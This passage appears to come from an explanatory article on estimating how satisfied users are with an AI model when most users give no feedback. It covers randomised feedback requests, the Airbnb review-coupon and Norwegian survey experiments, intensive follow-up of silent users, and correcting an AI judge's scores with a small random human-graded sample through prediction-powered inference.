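| Log post-treatment factors for everyone | Quality over all users, by mediator reweighting | Separation condition and positivity | Storage, and running classifiers on every conversation | The company processes conversations of people who gave no feedback |

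Logging costs the least to run, but it is the only one of the four that adds no outcomes for silent users. It can also be the most intrusive. Nam and colleagues had to analyse developers' prompts to measure sentiment, whereas a thumbs button works without access to the text. A company can reduce the intrusion by storing only a label, such as whether the user retried, and deleting the conversation. If some users opt out of logging, the corrected estimate no longer covers them.

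Random requests work best if the company selects the conversations before the model acts. If it asks after a retry or at the end of a long conversation, who sees the request depends on the model's behaviour. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) recommends sampling from all users instead of only those active in a particular period. This also brings in people who have stopped using the product. The analyst should keep volunteered ratings separate from those the company requested. Even with random requests, if 20% of the people asked respond and 70% of those are satisfied, the satisfied share of everyone asked could be anywhere from 14% to 94%.

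### Asking some people harder than others

Randomly varying how insistently the company asks for ratings creates an *instrument*, a variable that affects who responds but not the outcome itself. If response is unrelated to quality, the average rating should be the same for gentle and insistent requests. A difference shows selection, and the company can detect it without outcomes for users who don't respond.

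Airbnb ran an experiment of this kind from 2014 to 2016 on about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, describe how guests who hadn't reviewed their stay after about eight days got either a reminder or a reminder with the offer of a $25 coupon. The coupon raised the review rate from 24.17% to 37.01% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. Writing r for the response rate and m for the average rating, the average among people who responded only because of the coupon is

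(r₁m₁ − r₀m₀) / (r₁ − r₀) = (0.3701 × 4.41 − 0.2417 × 4.48) / 0.1284 ≈ 4.3 stars.

This assumes that the coupon didn't change what other guests wrote or discourage anyone from reviewing. It also leaves out the 63% who ignored the coupon. Fradkin and Holtz found more customer complaints among unreviewed stays than reviewed ones, so the average over all guests was probably lower still. The reviews therefore probably made guests look more satisfied than they were, while thumbs ratings are usually suspected of the opposite, which is a good reason to measure the direction of the bias on each product. Each additional review cost up to $72 because guests who would have reviewed anyway also got the coupon.

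Extending the trend from gentle to strong requests until it covers everyone can make the estimate much worse, as it did in the Norwegian survey. Dutz and colleagues randomly offered people different chances of winning about $110, and the best odds raised participation from 45.7% to 51.6%. But the people who joined because of the reward were even more likely to have had jobs than those who joined without one, so the share of respondents employed before the lockdown rose from 63% to 68%, further from the true 57%. Extending the trend in a straight line gave 77%, and a standard economic model of selection gave 83%.

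Of the people who answered only after a reminder, 55% were employed, compared with 65% of those who answered early without needing a reward. Dutz and colleagues conclude that some people see an invitation and decline, while others never notice it. A model that separated these two groups produced ranges that contained the true value for five of six outcomes, but it relied on an expert guess that 40% of people had never seen an invitation. An AI product has an advantage here because it can log whether the feedback request appeared on the user's screen.

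The variation also has to be strong enough to change who responds. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examines a survey that randomly varied an advance postcard, the questionnaire, the study's title and whether a prepaid reward was visible. Together these had no detectable effect on who responded, so the researchers couldn't use them as instruments and used records of repeated contact attempts instead. A company that only changes the colour of its rating button will probably have the same problem.

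### Following up people who did not respond

Suppose 200 of 10,000 users rate the assistant and 40% of them are satisfied. The company then picks 300 of the 9,800 silent users at random and contacts them repeatedly, showing them their conversation again and paying them for an answer. If all 300 reply and 75% are satisfied, the estimate for all users is

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.75 = 74%,

with an interval of about ±5 points. The follow-up works like an audit of unflagged outputs, except that people can refuse.

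If only 210 of the 300 reply, again with 75% satisfied, the worst-case range for all users is 52% to 82%, before allowing for sampling error. Without the follow-up, it would be 1% to 99%. Contacting 300 people intensively is therefore more useful than sending a weak request to all 9,800, provided most of the 300 reply.

A somewhat higher response rate isn't enough, because the additional people may be unusual too. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, used to advise researchers that raising response in a subsample and giving it more weight reduces bias, but it changed that advice because of the Norwegian results. Follow-up answers also come after a delay, so they may reflect a user's later experience with the assistant. The company may have no way to contact users without accounts, so it would have to ask them before they leave the page.

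### Using an AI judge with a small human sample

As with flagged outputs, having a language model judge every conversation fills the gaps but adds the judge's own errors. The remedy is to have people grade a small random sample and subtract the judge's average error:

estimate = average judge score over all conversations + average of (human score − judge score) over the human sample.

Suppose the judge approves 80% of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers grade a random 400 of them and approve 70%, while the judge approves 81% of the same 400. The judge's rate is 11 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 11 = 69%. This estimator is doubly robust, and its response model is known to be right because the company set each conversation's chance of review. *Prediction-powered inference*, a recent version of the method, also gives the judge's scores less weight when they track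 the human scores poorly.

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested prediction-powered inference on search results, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. Adding the judge's scores to 30 human-labelled queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as precise as using 48 human labels alone. Judging 3,000 queries helped almost as much as judging 60,000. In a working search system, combining 100 human labels with 8,400 AI judgements gave a ranking of three variants that an A/B test later confirmed. The judge's uncorrected scores couldn't separate the variants.

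The better the judge's scores predict human scores, the fewer human reviews are needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* calculates that if the judge explains 70% of the variation in human scores, 65 human reviews and 2,000 AI reviews are as precise as 200 human reviews alone. Even with unlimited AI reviews, at least 60 human reviews would be needed for that precision. If the judge explains only 10% of the variation, matching the precision of 100 human reviews takes 92 human reviews and 400 AI reviews.

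Each model version needs its own sample of human-graded answers, because the judge's error rates can differ between versions. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers from both versions, but 20% of bad answers from the old version and 50% from the new, whose mistakes are more polished. If the old version is right 70% of the time and the new one 65%, the judge accepts 69% and 76% of their answers. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on the old version gives 70% and 80%, which widens the new version's false lead from 7 points to 10.

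An AI judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The judge's score was the share of right answers it accepted plus the share of wrong ones it rejected, minus 1, so guessing scores 0. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. On these questions, applying the same correction to both models confidently favoured the wrong one. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered estimates with human labels for each model stayed reliable. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) also found that an AI judge agreed with human raters more closely on work produced with Claude than on work produced with GPT models.

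The human sample also has to be random. Checking the judge against thumbs ratings would reintroduce selection bias, because the judge's average error on rated conversations may differ from its error on the rest. Who gives the human scores also determines what the estimate measures. Reviewers can tell whether an answer is correct, but they may not know whether it helped the person who asked. If the company wants to know whether users were satisfied, the human scores should come from the randomly chosen users it follows up with, and the judge's scores can make the estimate from their few answers more precise.
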